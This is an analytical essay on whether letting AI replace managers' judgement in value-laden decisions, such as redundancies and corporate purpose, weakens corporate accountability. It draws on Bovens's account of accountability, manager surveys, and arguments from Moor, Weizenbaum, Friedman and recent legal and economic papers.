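# Does handing managers' judgement to AI weaken corporate accountability for decisions about values?

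## The decisions in question and what it means to answer for them

Many managers now use AI systems, including general chatbots such as ChatGPT, when they decide whom to promote, whose job to cut or which business to pursue. Better data would settle some of the decisions they bring to these systems, such as how many drivers a depot needs on a Friday. Others are value-laden, meaning that they also depend on what ought to count, and how much. The debate over AI and corporate accountability is mostly about value-laden decisions.

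### Three kinds of value-laden decision

Some decisions about values settle what a company is for. Imagine a pharmacy chain with a village branch that loses a little money every year and is the only pharmacy for miles. An accountant can forecast the loss, but the board must still decide whether serving the village is part of the chain's business or a cost to remove. Lawyers discuss such questions under the heading of "corporate purpose". *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal paper on boards that adopt AI, contrasts two answers. Under shareholder primacy, directors run the company for the profit of its investors. Under stakeholder theory, employees and others the company affects have claims of their own, which the board should weigh.

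Other decisions determine whom the company treats as expendable. A distribution firm has to cut 40 of its 400 warehouse jobs. If it keeps the fastest workers, it will dismiss several people with decades of service and a man who has just come back from cancer treatment. If it keeps the longest-serving, output will fall. Even if all the manager's figures are correct, neither they nor the law can settle the choice. According to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence*, on a strict shareholder view, employees' interests are legal and not moral, and replacing a worker with an AI tool is not in itself unfair dismissal if the selection process is fair.

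A company also decides what it stands for and what it refuses to do. For example, a camera maker might receive a lawful and profitable order from a government that wants to identify protesters. Sales forecasts are relevant, but the directors cannot work out from them whether their company should accept the order.

People settle such matters with managerial judgement, which means weighing considerations that have no agreed common measure and deciding the particular case. Optimisation, by contrast, means choosing the option that scores highest on a stated objective. In the warehouse, it can't start until somebody has said how much output a year of service is worth.

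### What accountability requires

The most useful definition of accountability for this purpose comes from the study of government. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted to test critics' claims that the European Union suffered from "accountability deficits", but found that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he therefore defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

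Suppose a worker dismissed from the warehouse brings a claim before an employment tribunal. The actor is whoever must give the account, which can be a person (the manager who picked the forty names) or an organisation (the firm). The forum is whoever receives the account, in this case the tribunal. It could also be a superior, an auditor or a journalist, and need not be the actor's boss. The actor must be under an obligation to come forward, which can be formal, such as a summons, or informal, arising from custom or public pressure.

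The actor owes that forum an explanation and justification of its conduct. A press release to the world at large falls short, because nobody in particular is entitled to reply. The forum has to be able to question whether the actor's information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It can then approve, criticise or condemn the conduct.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require possible consequences, because without them an actor is merely supplying information, but he doesn't require that anyone actually suffer a penalty. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because the word covers a ruined reputation as well as a fine, and because the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who exposes mismanagement, for example, usually has to leave enforcement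 to parliament.

Under this definition, neither transparency nor control amounts to accountability, though companies often offer them in its place. A firm that publishes the formula behind its redundancies is transparent, but it has not been held to account if nobody can question it about the formula and impose consequences based on the answer. Control is the power to direct what happens. A manager who can switch off the ranking software has control over it, but may never have to justify a dismissal to anyone. Accountability in Bovens's sense also concerns past conduct, although people who expect to be questioned later tend to behave differently beforehand.

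Responsibility and liability are both distinct from accountability. Suppose that software ranked the 400 warehouse workers, and that two years earlier a data analyst had set it to count days of absence against a worker without excluding medical leave. The man back from cancer treatment loses his job and wins his claim. The firm is liable, so it has a legal duty to compensate him, which it can have even if no director did anything blameworthy. The warehouse manager is accountable, and has to explain the dismissal to the tribunal and to head office. Responsibility means that a decision can fairly be attributed to someone for praise or blame, and here it lies largely with the analyst, who has since left. If the analyst had good reason to believe that the absence data already left out medical leave, nobody may be responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough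 control over the system, or knowledge of what it would do, to deserve the blame for the harm.

Large organisations had a similar problem long before AI. Bovens calls it the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Courts often deal with this by holding the organisation to account for the collective result, without establishing which official met which criteria for blame. Bovens thinks it morally better to judge each person by what that person did. He gives the example of the fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, where a director who ordered secret accounts was in a very different position from a statistician who only processed data. A company can therefore be held fully to account without anyone establishing which individuals were to blame. One disagreement in this debate is whether that is enough.

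### From help to substitution

AI enters a decision by degrees. In a redundancy round the steps might look like this:

1. The system summarises. It condenses appraisals and messages, and the manager reads the result and chooses. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has described something close to this, as Jourdan (2026) recounts in *AI Automates Routine Management and Raises the Value of Leadership*: he used AI to summarise internal communication, and it highlighted a quiet engineer whom colleagues had overlooked for promotion.
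2. The system ranks. It puts the 400 workers in order, and the manager decides what to do with the order.
3. The system sets the default. The bottom forty lose their jobs unless the manager takes a name off the list.
4. The system decides subject to sign-off. Nothing happens until a person approves the list, and what that approval is worth has become an issue in a lawsuit over layoffs at Meta.
5. The system decides alone, and the letters go out. Experimental AI-run businesses take many of their everyday decisions in this way.

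Substitution means that the system does the weighing a manager would have done, whether or not a person formally approves the result. It can happen as early as the second step, not only at the fifth, because any ranking of 400 people has to weigh speed, service and attendance against one another. A manager who accepts the bottom forty without asking how the list was made has given only formal approval. Even a summary can have this effect if it omits the one fact that would have changed the manager's mind. But a manager at the fourth step who reads the files, asks why a name is there and rearranges the list is still exercising judgement.

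*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) offers a theory of how executives can come to approve decisions without adequate access to the grounds for them, even when no one makes an obvious error. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. At each stage some assumption, doubt or dissent may drop out, which Hill calls "qualification attrition". The result is a "formation–authorisation gap" between the grounds the commitment needs and the grounds the person approving it can find, understand and challenge. The gap does not depend on whether the AI is a black box, since every caveat can be lost on the way to the executive even when the system is explainable, while an opaque system can do little harm if its tested limits and uncertainties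 reach the executive intact.

Hill acknowledges that human advisers and ordinary reports have always produced such gaps. He thinks AI can change the volume and speed of the material, and how easy it is to produce explanations that look complete. His article is a conceptual synthesis with no data of its own, so it proposes a mechanism but doesn't show how often it operates. It identifies the executive's ability to justify a decision as the part of Bovens's relationship most at risk. The executive may have no justification to give, having never formed or examined one, but keeps the authority to decide and the obligation to give an account. A forum can still summon, question and punish that executive.

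### How far companies have gone

The best independent figures come from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of firms in the United States had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are an upper bound on AI use, because the definition includes any software that automates part of a manager's job, even a shift scheduler with no AI. Tools closer to value-laden decisions were rarer. Across all six countries, 23% of firms had one for rewarding good performance and 14% had one for sanctioning poor performance, although American firms commonly used tools of every type.

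The OECD also asked managers who use such tools what problems they had seen. The most common problem was unclear accountability after a wrong decision, at 28%, followed by inability to follow the tool's logic and poor protection of workers' health, both at 27%. In the same survey, 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions.

Most of the figures on AI in particular come from businesses with something to sell. Resume Builder, a résumé and career website, polled 1,342 US managers online in June 2025. Its *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* (2025) reports that 65% used AI at work and that 94% of those users brought it into decisions about their own staff. Of the managers who did so, 77% used it for promotions, 88% to draft performance improvement plans (formal documents that often precede a dismissal), 66% for layoffs and 64% for terminations. Those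 who used it for terminations made up roughly four in ten of all the managers polled. About a fifth of the users let AI decide without human input often or all the time.

ResumeTemplates.com, which sells résumé templates, ran a narrower poll in July 2026 of 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees (*3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off*, 2026). All of them already used AI for decisions about their staff, so the "3 in 5" in the title does not describe managers in general. Of these managers, 59% used it to help decide layoffs and 58% to help decide firings, and 43% had at least occasionally let it make a layoff decision with no human review. Yet 91% said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with, which a manager can do only after reviewing it.

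Surveys of personnel departments suggest more limited use of AI. SHRM, a US association of human resources (HR) professionals that sells membership, certification and training, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Only 39% worked in HR functions that had adopted AI, most often for recruiting, with employee relations among the least affected areas. SHRM did not weight the answers, and it gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Littler's *Annual Employer Survey Report* (2026) found that 54% of respondents used AI in HR, from a pool of over 300 US executives, in-house lawyers and HR staff. Only 41% said their organisation limited AI for certain functions or decisions. Littler is a law firm that represents employers and sells advice on this kind of risk.

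Part of the difference may be that employers don't know about all of their managers' AI use. More than half of the AI-using managers in the Resume Builder poll relied mainly on ChatGPT, which a manager can open without telling the personnel department. *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks of Unsanctioned AI Use*, by lawyers at the firm Proskauer, suggests that managers may use AI for personnel decisions more than their employers realise, though it begins with the caution "If a recent survey is to be believed". It also matters who was surveyed. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that only half of the 23,717 US employees polled by Gallup in February 2026 used AI in their jobs even a few times a year.

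A recent survey suggests that HR professionals also use AI to challenge managers' judgement, not only to replace it. HiBob, which sells a people-management platform and so has an interest in the result, asked HR professionals how they use AI to review decisions about staff. According to The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026), 51% said AI informed promotions, 42% said it informed redundancies, and 73% had used it to challenge a manager's proposal. A manager whose proposal is challenged has to defend it, which in Bovens's terms makes the manager more accountable.

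American managers who use AI commonly use it to help with promotions and dismissals, and some let it decide without review. It is unknown how often AI's judgement replaces the manager's in less extreme cases, because the surveys do not separate different degrees of use. A manager who asked AI to summarise appraisals and one who pasted in the staff list and copied out the answer can both truthfully say that they used AI to help decide a layoff.

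### The disputed claim

Quartz's *The rise of the AI 'algorithmic boss'* (2025) asked whether companies will know who is responsible for mistakes if AI makes management decisions. The underlying claim is that letting AI replace managers' judgement in value-laden decisions weakens corporate accountability, because it leaves nobody who can justify the decision and fairly bear its consequences. Those who accept this claim hold that people must make these decisions and answer for them. Some opponents argue that AI can decide as well as managers, or better. Others think AI changes little about who is accountable, since the company and the people who run it remain answerable whatever tools they use.

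## The view that people must make these decisions and answer for them

The case for keeping people in charge usually begins with the difference between pursuing a goal and choosing one. In Fast Company's *Boards of directors have critical new responsibilities in the AI era*, the entrepreneur and management writer Faisal Hoque argues that algorithms can help a company pursue its goals and analyse trade-offs, but cannot by themselves determine what is worth pursuing. He is replying to Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Pichai has called the chief executive's job "one of the easier things" to hand over to AI, and Altman thinks it would be embarrassing if another large company put an AI system in charge before his did.

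### What a company is for

Hoque concedes that an AI system could replace the chief executive if business had a single fixed goal, such as maximising returns to shareholders, as the economist Milton Friedman recommended. Hoque prefers the view of Peter Drucker, whom many regard as the founder of modern management theory. Drucker saw the corporation as a social institution, one of the main structures through which people organise their lives together. In Hoque's summary of Drucker, a company needs profit to survive, but profit is not its purpose.

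Choosing between Friedman and Drucker is a decision about values, and a company can't avoid it by buying an AI system. If the directors of the pharmacy chain tell the system to maximise profit, they have already sided with Friedman, and the system can then work out the best month to close the village branch. If they had decided that serving the village was part of the business, the same system could have looked for the cheapest way to keep the branch open.

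This argument works well against a system that maximises whatever number it is given, but less well against a chatbot, which can write a mission statement and argue for it. Hoque's claim that algorithms cannot determine what is worth pursuing could mean that they would do it badly, or that their answer would carry no authority. Drucker's work doesn't settle the matter either. Hill finds in it a good reason to ask whose objectives an AI-assisted evaluation serves, but no proof that executive judgement can't be computed.

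The idea that somebody has to look after a company's ends is older than business computing. Philip Selznick, an American sociologist, devoted a chapter of his 1957 book *Leadership in Administration* to the difference between routine and critical decisions. Robert Rosen (2011), in *Foreword to Selznick's Leadership in Administration*, explains that Selznick thought running an organisation smoothly matters only once the organisation has concrete aims and values. AcaWiki's summary of the book, *Leadership in administration*, quotes Selznick as saying that an executive who takes on the job of providing those values "becomes a statesman". *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, a later chapter on his ideas, describes a continual tension between an organisation's technical side, which has economic goals, and the values it takes from its members and its place in society,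 both of which the leader has to protect.

Selznick did not think that holding high office amounted to leadership, and he thought organisations could sometimes do without leadership. A chain could therefore have a human chief executive but nobody who looks after its values. His theory supports keeping that work going, which is not quite the same as keeping people in their posts.

Pope Leo XIV goes further and rules out some of the ends a company might choose. He writes in the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, that the "pursuit of greater profits cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs". Hoque's Fast Company article opens with this passage. The Pope argues that a human being is an end and not a means, so the economy has to serve human dignity and the common good.

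In the warehouse, that would count against dismissing forty people as a matter of policy to enlarge a healthy profit. It might allow the same cut if the firm would otherwise close. The passage limits what the firm may decide, whoever decides it. Directors who sacrificed the jobs for extra profit would be in breach even if they had thought long and carefully, and a firm could comply by following an AI system's recommendation to keep everyone. The passage is good support for treating redundancies as value-laden, but it doesn't show that a person has to make the decision.

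### Assumptions that nobody at the company chose

A board can also give up its choice of goals without noticing. According to Hoque, every AI tool comes with assumptions about things such as evidence, causation and risk. Developers choose some of these assumptions, though they may never encounter the companies that use their product, and others emerge during training.

Suppose the warehouse firm buys its ranking software from a supplier that rates workers by parcels handled per hour, because most of the supplier's customers record that figure. Once the manager starts using the ranking, thirty years of service counts for nothing, though nobody at the firm ever proposed that. If a dismissed worker asks why, the manager can describe the software but can't defend putting speed ahead of length of service, having never known that the ranking did so. Hoque wants boards to get such assumptions in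 writing before they approve a major system.

Hoque gives no example of a company that this has happened to, and consultants and accounting rules bring in assumptions too. He also has a commercial interest, since he founded a consultancy, SHADOKA, where one of his partners helps businesses adopt "philosophy-led frameworks". Still, it is easy to see how the process would work, even without bad intentions on either side.

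### Judgement below the boardroom

Many value-laden decisions never reach a board. Hoque and two of his partners, the philosopher Pranay Sanklecha and the historian of ideas Paul Scade, discuss the role of middle managers in *The looming AI risk* (2026), published by the business school IMD. They reject the familiar view that leaders choose the direction and managers merely carry it out, because no strategy can specify in advance everything that its execution will require. If managers did no more than carry out instructions, a company would have every reason to replace them with anything faster and cheaper. The three writers give a practical and an ethical reason why people have to supply what the strategy leaves out.

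The practical reason is that many considerations have no common scale. For example, a manager who has to tell an employee that his work is not good enough must think about his need to hear the truth, his state that day, the relationship she hopes to keep and what the rest of the team will conclude. More data would not give her a formula, because the difficulty is not a lack of measurements.

The ethical reason is that managers' decisions change people's lives. According to the IMD article, ethical choices "must remain the privilege and the responsibility of human beings". The job itself creates duties, much as a judge must be impartial in court but may favour her own children at home. A manager must answer for whatever she implements, and cannot excuse it by saying that she followed an algorithm. Hoque and his partners apply this even to doctors at the insurer Cigna who approved computer-generated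 refusals in batches. A manager must also recognise cases that a policy's writers never foresaw, such as that of a warehouse worker just back from cancer treatment. And because she sees how a policy affects people, she must speak up when it does harm.

As written, the ethical reason is far too broad. The three writers extend it to any decision that affects human lives, which would include how many drivers a depot needs on a Friday. Yet they also see no point in keeping people in tasks that are truly mechanical. A more defensible version would apply only to decisions that depend on values, though somebody would then have to say which ones do.

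### Practical wisdom

Aristotle called the skill that Hoque and his partners describe *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. It is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for when no rule settles it, and to act accordingly. He thought the young could excel at geometry but not at *phronesis*, because it takes experience. *In search of Phronesis* (Shotter and Tsoukas, 2014) applies the idea to leaders who face ambiguity, surprise and conflicting values. Shotter and Tsoukas complain that management scholars have mostly treated judgement as a rational procedure, and so have missed things such as the role of emotions.

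If practical wisdom comes from experience, managers who leave judgements to AI may stop developing it. Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues develop this worry in a 2026 paper in the *Academy of Management Review*, which the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers’ judgement unless used carefully* summarises. A manager with an hour to resolve a grievance, for example, might describe it to ChatGPT and follow its advice without talking to either employee. She would save time but miss conversations that would have taught her something about the employees and about disputes. Lindebaum and his colleagues call this gradual loss "epistemic de-skilling", and expect it mostly where managers are under intense time pressure.

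They also describe the reverse, in which a manager can use AI to challenge her assumptions, explore other scenarios and test her reasoning. AI systems often explain their answers poorly, so a manager who has to justify her decision must work out the missing reasons herself. The researchers think this "up-skilling" takes persistent effort and is most likely when managers know they will have to answer for the result.

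The paper offers a theoretical model and doesn't measure how managers' skills change. If the model is right, substituting AI for managers' judgement leaves fewer managers able to justify a decision, and managers who never expect to justify one have less reason to resist the substitution. If a company let AI decide on redundancies for five years and then wanted its managers to decide again, it might find that nobody there had learned how.

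Hill, who also draws on work about practical wisdom, points out that human approval does not show that an AI-assisted decision is ethically adequate. Practical wisdom can be spread among several people, so it is no special reason to concentrate responsibility in the chief executive.

### The IBM line and its origins

The best-known version of the accountability argument, a single typed page, is that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Hoque, Sanklecha and Scade, like many others, attribute it to an IBM training manual from nearly fifty years ago.

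The evidence for that is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 tweet whose author said the page came from internal IBM training in 1979. Somebody had reportedly found it among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and could not find it. The page could still be genuine, because IBM's branch offices commonly produced material that never reached the archive. But both the date and the source depend on one person's account, so citing it as IBM policy is unjustified.

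A better documented version comes from the philosopher James Moor, who wrote in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that "one cannot sue a computer". He was partly replying to Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had become a sharp critic of his own field.

In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's own sentences into questions. He was startled by how quickly and deeply users became emotionally involved with it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) distinguished deciding from choosing. He argued that deciding is a computation, which someone could eventually program, while choosing comes from judgement, which can take in non-mathematical factors such as emotion.

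*The Limits of Computation*, a study of ELIZA and its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, quotes his admission that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right. He objected that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also foresaw the problem of accountability, writing in 1972 that "no human is any longer responsible" for what the machine says. That left nobody with a basis for challenging it because, in Bovens's terms, the forum would have no actor to question.

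Weizenbaum quoted the political theorist Hannah Arendt's description of policymakers who "did not judge; they calculated". Arendt was writing about people, and by the same standard a manager who dismisses the forty slowest workers because a spreadsheet ranks them at the bottom has not judged either, even if no AI was involved.

Moor thought that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A computer may be an outsider to human affairs, but so is a foreign doctor in a remote community, who may still treat patients better than anyone born there. In his view, people should judge a computer's grounds for a decision on their merits, and those grounds might one day be excellent. Yet Moor also concluded that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or their order of priority. He could hold both positions because he separated questions that the IBM line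 combines.

### The argument step by step

With its missing steps filled in, the argument about accountability runs as follows:

1. Some of a company's decisions are value-laden.
2. To make such a decision, someone or something has to weigh the competing considerations in the particular case.
3. The company owes the people affected somebody who can justify that weighing and fairly bear the consequences.
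4. An AI system cannot fill that role.
5. A person who approves the result without having done the weighing cannot fill it either.
6. So when an AI system does the weighing, nobody fills the role, and people should therefore do the weighing themselves.

The IBM line's ban on computers making management decisions doesn't follow from their lack of accountability alone, because a manager could let the computer choose and then answer for the choice, as a dog's owner answers for a bite. Supporters of the ban also have to show that someone who merely approves a decision can't properly answer for it.

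Hoque and his partners seem to undermine their own argument by insisting that a manager who clicks "approve" owns the decision. If she does, somebody is answerable, and the reason for the ban disappears. The best reply on their behalf is that she owns only part of it. When the dismissed man asks the tribunal why his illness counted against him, the manager can admit that she never looked at his file, and she may deserve to be punished for that. But she still can't explain why he lost his job and the man next to him kept his. Without that explanation, punishing her falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense.

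Others would dispute that the role has to belong to an individual, since a tribunal can also demand an explanation from the firm.

### Three claims that can come apart

People who defend this view tend to mix three claims: that AI judges value-laden decisions badly, that it has no standing to make them, and that nobody can hold it to account for them. *Purpose Not Prediction*, an article listed by the business school INSEAD, separates the first two when it suggests that managers could remain necessary if their ability "(and rights)" to define higher-level goals continue to set them apart from AI. Even strong evidence about who is better able to define those goals would not show a company who has the right to do so.

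In Moor's view, we have to test AI to find out whether it judges badly. A track record is enough if the standards are clear. Someone who keeps picking winning horses is good at picking horses, whatever reasons they give. The reasons matter more when the standards are fuzzy. Nobody can count a professor's correct grades, but a colleague can read the justification for each one. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its conclusions. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

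Redundancies are among the decisions that have no agreed right answers. If a firm's AI chose forty people for redundancy, the firm could not show that the choice was right by pointing to the AI's past record. It would have to give the reasons for the choice and let others examine them.

This claim about bad judgement could be true on its own. Suppose a country let AI systems own property, appear in court and pay damages, and the warehouse firm's shareholders and staff voted to put one in charge of redundancies. If it turned out to be crude and insensitive, it would be bad at the job even though it had standing and could be held to account, at least if paying damages is enough. An objection based only on bad judgement would forbid using AI wherever a manager would judge better, and would lapse as soon as the system improved. It would also count against many managers, whose own judgement is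 poor. Today's systems can do far more than MYCIN could, so anyone who rests the whole case on incompetence should expect to keep revising it.

Being good at making a decision doesn't give anyone standing, meaning the right to make it. Many people might be able to make an American president's decisions well, as Moor observes, but only the president has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election. A consultant may understand the village better than the directors do, explain herself clearly and carry insurance in case she is wrong, but she has no right to close the pharmacy because nobody has given her that authority. An AI system could likewise be competent and answerable without having the right to decide.

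Under the standing claim, AI could not settle what the company is for or what it refuses to do, however well it reasoned. The camera maker's directors could ask it for the best arguments against the government's order, but would have to make the refusal themselves. Defenders of the claim need to explain why a board that can delegate such decisions to a manager could not delegate them to a machine. People's wish to keep the decision is not a sufficient reason. Moor rejected that as a general rule because a computer that diagnosed illness far better than doctors might save many lives.

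Moor's own reason applies only to ultimate goals. We judge every other decision by these goals and have nothing further by which to judge a change in them, so a computer that altered them could turn its work away from human ends. Moor thought this would restrict computers very little, because people seldom revise goals such as reducing suffering or seeking truth. But he also barred computers from setting priorities among basic values, which could restrict them a great deal. Any ranking of 400 workers sets some priority between output and loyalty. It is hard to say whether that priority is basic enough to fall under the ban. If it is, the ban covers much of a company's personnel management rather than almost nothing in the company.

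An AI system that judges superbly and has every right to decide may still be impossible to hold to account. Even if shareholders and staff had voted for it and its reasons persuaded everyone who read them, it would have no salary to lose and, under the law as Moor described it, no money to pay with. If this objection is right, a company must not name a computer as the decision-maker in place of a person. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. The announcement hides the fact that someone else chose the size of the cut and the use of seniority.

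It would not, however, forbid the company to use the computer. Moor's remedy was for people to remain responsible for asking what the system is competent to do, how anyone has shown that competence, and why, given our values, it should decide in place of a person. He warned that economic incentives could easily stop them from asking. The warehouse firm could meet the objection by naming a director to answer for every list the system produces, if the director could explain why each person was on it.

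## The view that AI can decide as well as managers, or better

People who would let AI make value-laden decisions usually compare it with the managers companies have now. Many of those managers are inconsistent, biased or self-interested, and few have to explain a hard choice in detail. If an AI system would choose better and leave a record that others could check, a company that insists on human judgement gets worse decisions and possibly less accountability.

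Hoque objects to remarks about AI chief executives that Pichai and Altman made in November 2025, Pichai to the BBC and Altman to the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. Altman also told Cowen he had no doubt that an AI would someday run OpenAI much better than he does. Both men were making predictions, and both run companies that sell AI. Their predictions still need an explanation of why a chief executive's decisions are the kind a machine could get right.

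### Profit as the only goal

The simplest explanation comes from Friedman's 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*, "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits". Friedman argues that an executive works for the owners and has a duty to do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who gives up profit for a social cause is in effect taxing other people and deciding how to spend the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do either. This is partly a theory of accountability, because owners can judge an executive more easily against one goal than against several, when he can point to whichever went well.

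If Friedman is right, many value-laden decisions become difficult forecasts. The pharmacy chain keeps its village branch only if the goodwill is worth more than the loss. The distribution firm dismisses the forty workers who would add least to future profit, as far as employment law allows. The camera maker accepts the government's order unless doing so would lose the company more business than it gained. Each decision requires handling a lot of information and estimating probabilities, which AI systems are good at.

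Even Friedman's executive has to make some judgements. No database records whether ethical custom allows a firm to dismiss a man who has just returned from cancer treatment. Friedman also accepted that some owners, such as the founders of a hospital, might want something other than profit, and then someone has to choose what the system should maximise.

### Slow, biased and inconsistent managers

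Paul Cheek, who teaches entrepreneurship at MIT, predicts that the firms most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop "for decisions that a machine could have made yesterday" (from his 2026 book, excerpted in MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*). Lukas Petersson, who co-founded the AI research company Andon Labs, expects companies with no human staff to undercut existing ones entirely, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, a firm that kept its managers for the sake of accountability might not survive.

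Cheek adds that he means only decisions that might not require a person. Speed is a weak reason to automate most value-laden decisions. The warehouse firm would gain very little by choosing its forty names in a minute instead of a fortnight, since it does this once every few years and the workers' notice periods last for weeks.

The argument from human failings is a much stronger challenge to those who want people to decide. A manager choosing the forty names may protect her friends, punish somebody who complained last year, or read the last files less carefully than the first because it is late. She may not know she is doing it, and if she does, she is unlikely to tell the tribunal. With a scoring system, the firm can write the criteria down, test them on past cases before anyone loses a job, and let an outsider check the results.

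Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They argue that discrimination by a person is hard to prove, because an employer who turns down a woman can nearly always give another reason, and nobody can check whether it is the real one. With an algorithm, investigators can find out what its designers told it to predict, which data they trained it on and which facts about a candidate it used. They can also run it again with one fact changed. But the law must make firms keep the data and the records, or an algorithm can conceal discrimination as well as a manager can.

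In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan put names associated with different groups on the same résumés and had three language models match them to jobs. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and women's names in only 11%. They were badly biased, but the researchers could show this by changing only the names. Researchers have long sent employers fictitious applications in the same way, but this normally reveals a pattern across many employers and little about any one manager.

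Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) reports a more favourable result from a field experiment with about 70,000 job applicants. Some had an interview with a human recruiter and others with an AI voice agent. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% more new hires still in the job after a month. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, though, so the experiment supports using AI to collect evidence about candidates more than it supports letting AI choose between them.

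An audit can also show only some of what a dismissed worker would want to know. It can show that the warehouse ranking counts medical leave as absence, or that it treats men and women alike, but not how much output a year of service ought to be worth. It does, however, reveal the figure the firm used, which a union or tribunal can then challenge. A manager who weighed output against service in her head may never have had a figure to disclose.

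Only systems with fixed, written criteria have this advantage, and many managers use ChatGPT instead. A chatbot may rank the same forty people differently when someone rewords the question, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the ranking. A manager who pastes in the staff list and keeps no copy leaves less to audit than one who fills in a paper form.

### Substitution as a question of cost

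*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when a firm should give a task to an AI system. Each person or AI system that could do the task has a direct cost. For a person, this depends on pay, skill and place in the hierarchy. For an AI system, it includes running costs, a cost for the capability the task needs, and a share of the fixed development cost that shrinks as the firm uses the system more. The model then adjusts both costs for the risks that people will make mistakes, miss work or leave, and that AI systems will be unreliable, break rules or harm the firm's reputation.

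The "principle" in the title is that a firm lowers its risk-adjusted cost by moving a task from a person to an AI system exactly when the system's risk-adjusted cost is below the person's. This is nearly a truism, so the interesting part is mostly what goes into the two costs.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a firm adds the expected cost of risks to the direct cost of each redundancy decision. A manager's time costs £400 per decision and her mistakes cost another £100 on average, for a total of £500. An AI system costs £20 per decision to run, and the firm expects its errors, fines and bad publicity to cost another £240. Developing the system cost £10,000. Over 40 decisions, that adds £250 to each, so the total is £510 and the manager is cheaper. Over 400 decisions, it adds only £25, so the total is £285 and the system is much cheaper.

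In the basic version of the model, the firm gives the whole task to either humans or AI, whichever is cheaper, and splits it only if they cost the same. A small fall in the price of AI could therefore move every redundancy decision in a company from managers to AI. The firm might use both if the model included a constraint requiring a minimum share of human work.

Accountability counts in the model mainly as part of the £240. If the dismissed man can sue, or a newspaper can embarrass the firm, the expected cost of using AI goes up and the firm has a reason to keep the manager. The calculation gives no separate value to the explanation he is owed. The firm could also lower the £240 by making dismissals harder to challenge, and AI would then be the better choice under the model even though the man was worse off. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully model how firms allocate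 decision rights and accountability between people and AI. Their model is useful for predicting how a cost-conscious firm would respond to penalties, but not for deciding whom the firm should be prepared to answer to.

### Owners who instruct a machine directly

Frank Fagan, a law professor in Houston, reaches a similar conclusion by asking why companies have managers. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) explains that company law encourages owners to delegate because owners can't foresee everything that might happen. An owner could order a manager to buy raw materials at a set price, but the market might fall the next day, the supplier might be unreliable, or there might be rumours of trouble with its workforce. It is better to let the manager use her discretion.

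Managers' discretion is worth less when the best decision can be computed. Owners can work it out themselves or instruct a machine to keep doing so, and can put the instructions in the company's charter, its by-laws or a contract. Fagan thinks owners may eventually leave much of the monitoring to machines too. The duties of loyalty and care that govern managers' discretion would matter less, because managers would have less discretion to abuse. A manager would become more like a trustee, whose main job is to protect the property.

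A machine that follows the charter would appeal to anyone who shares Friedman's view of the executive as the owners' employee, because it has no friends to protect or bonus to earn. But Fagan says that no corporation today does without managerial discretion, and that machines will not be able to compute all of a company's decisions as long as some changes remain unforeseeable or poorly understood. His main example is a newsletter that automatically gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects the payments.

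A decision about redundancies would be computable in his sense only if the owners had already said how much weight to give length of service, speed of work and sickness absence. They would then have made the value judgement themselves, perhaps years before they knew whom it would affect. The people with the best claim to an explanation would have to seek it from the shareholders.

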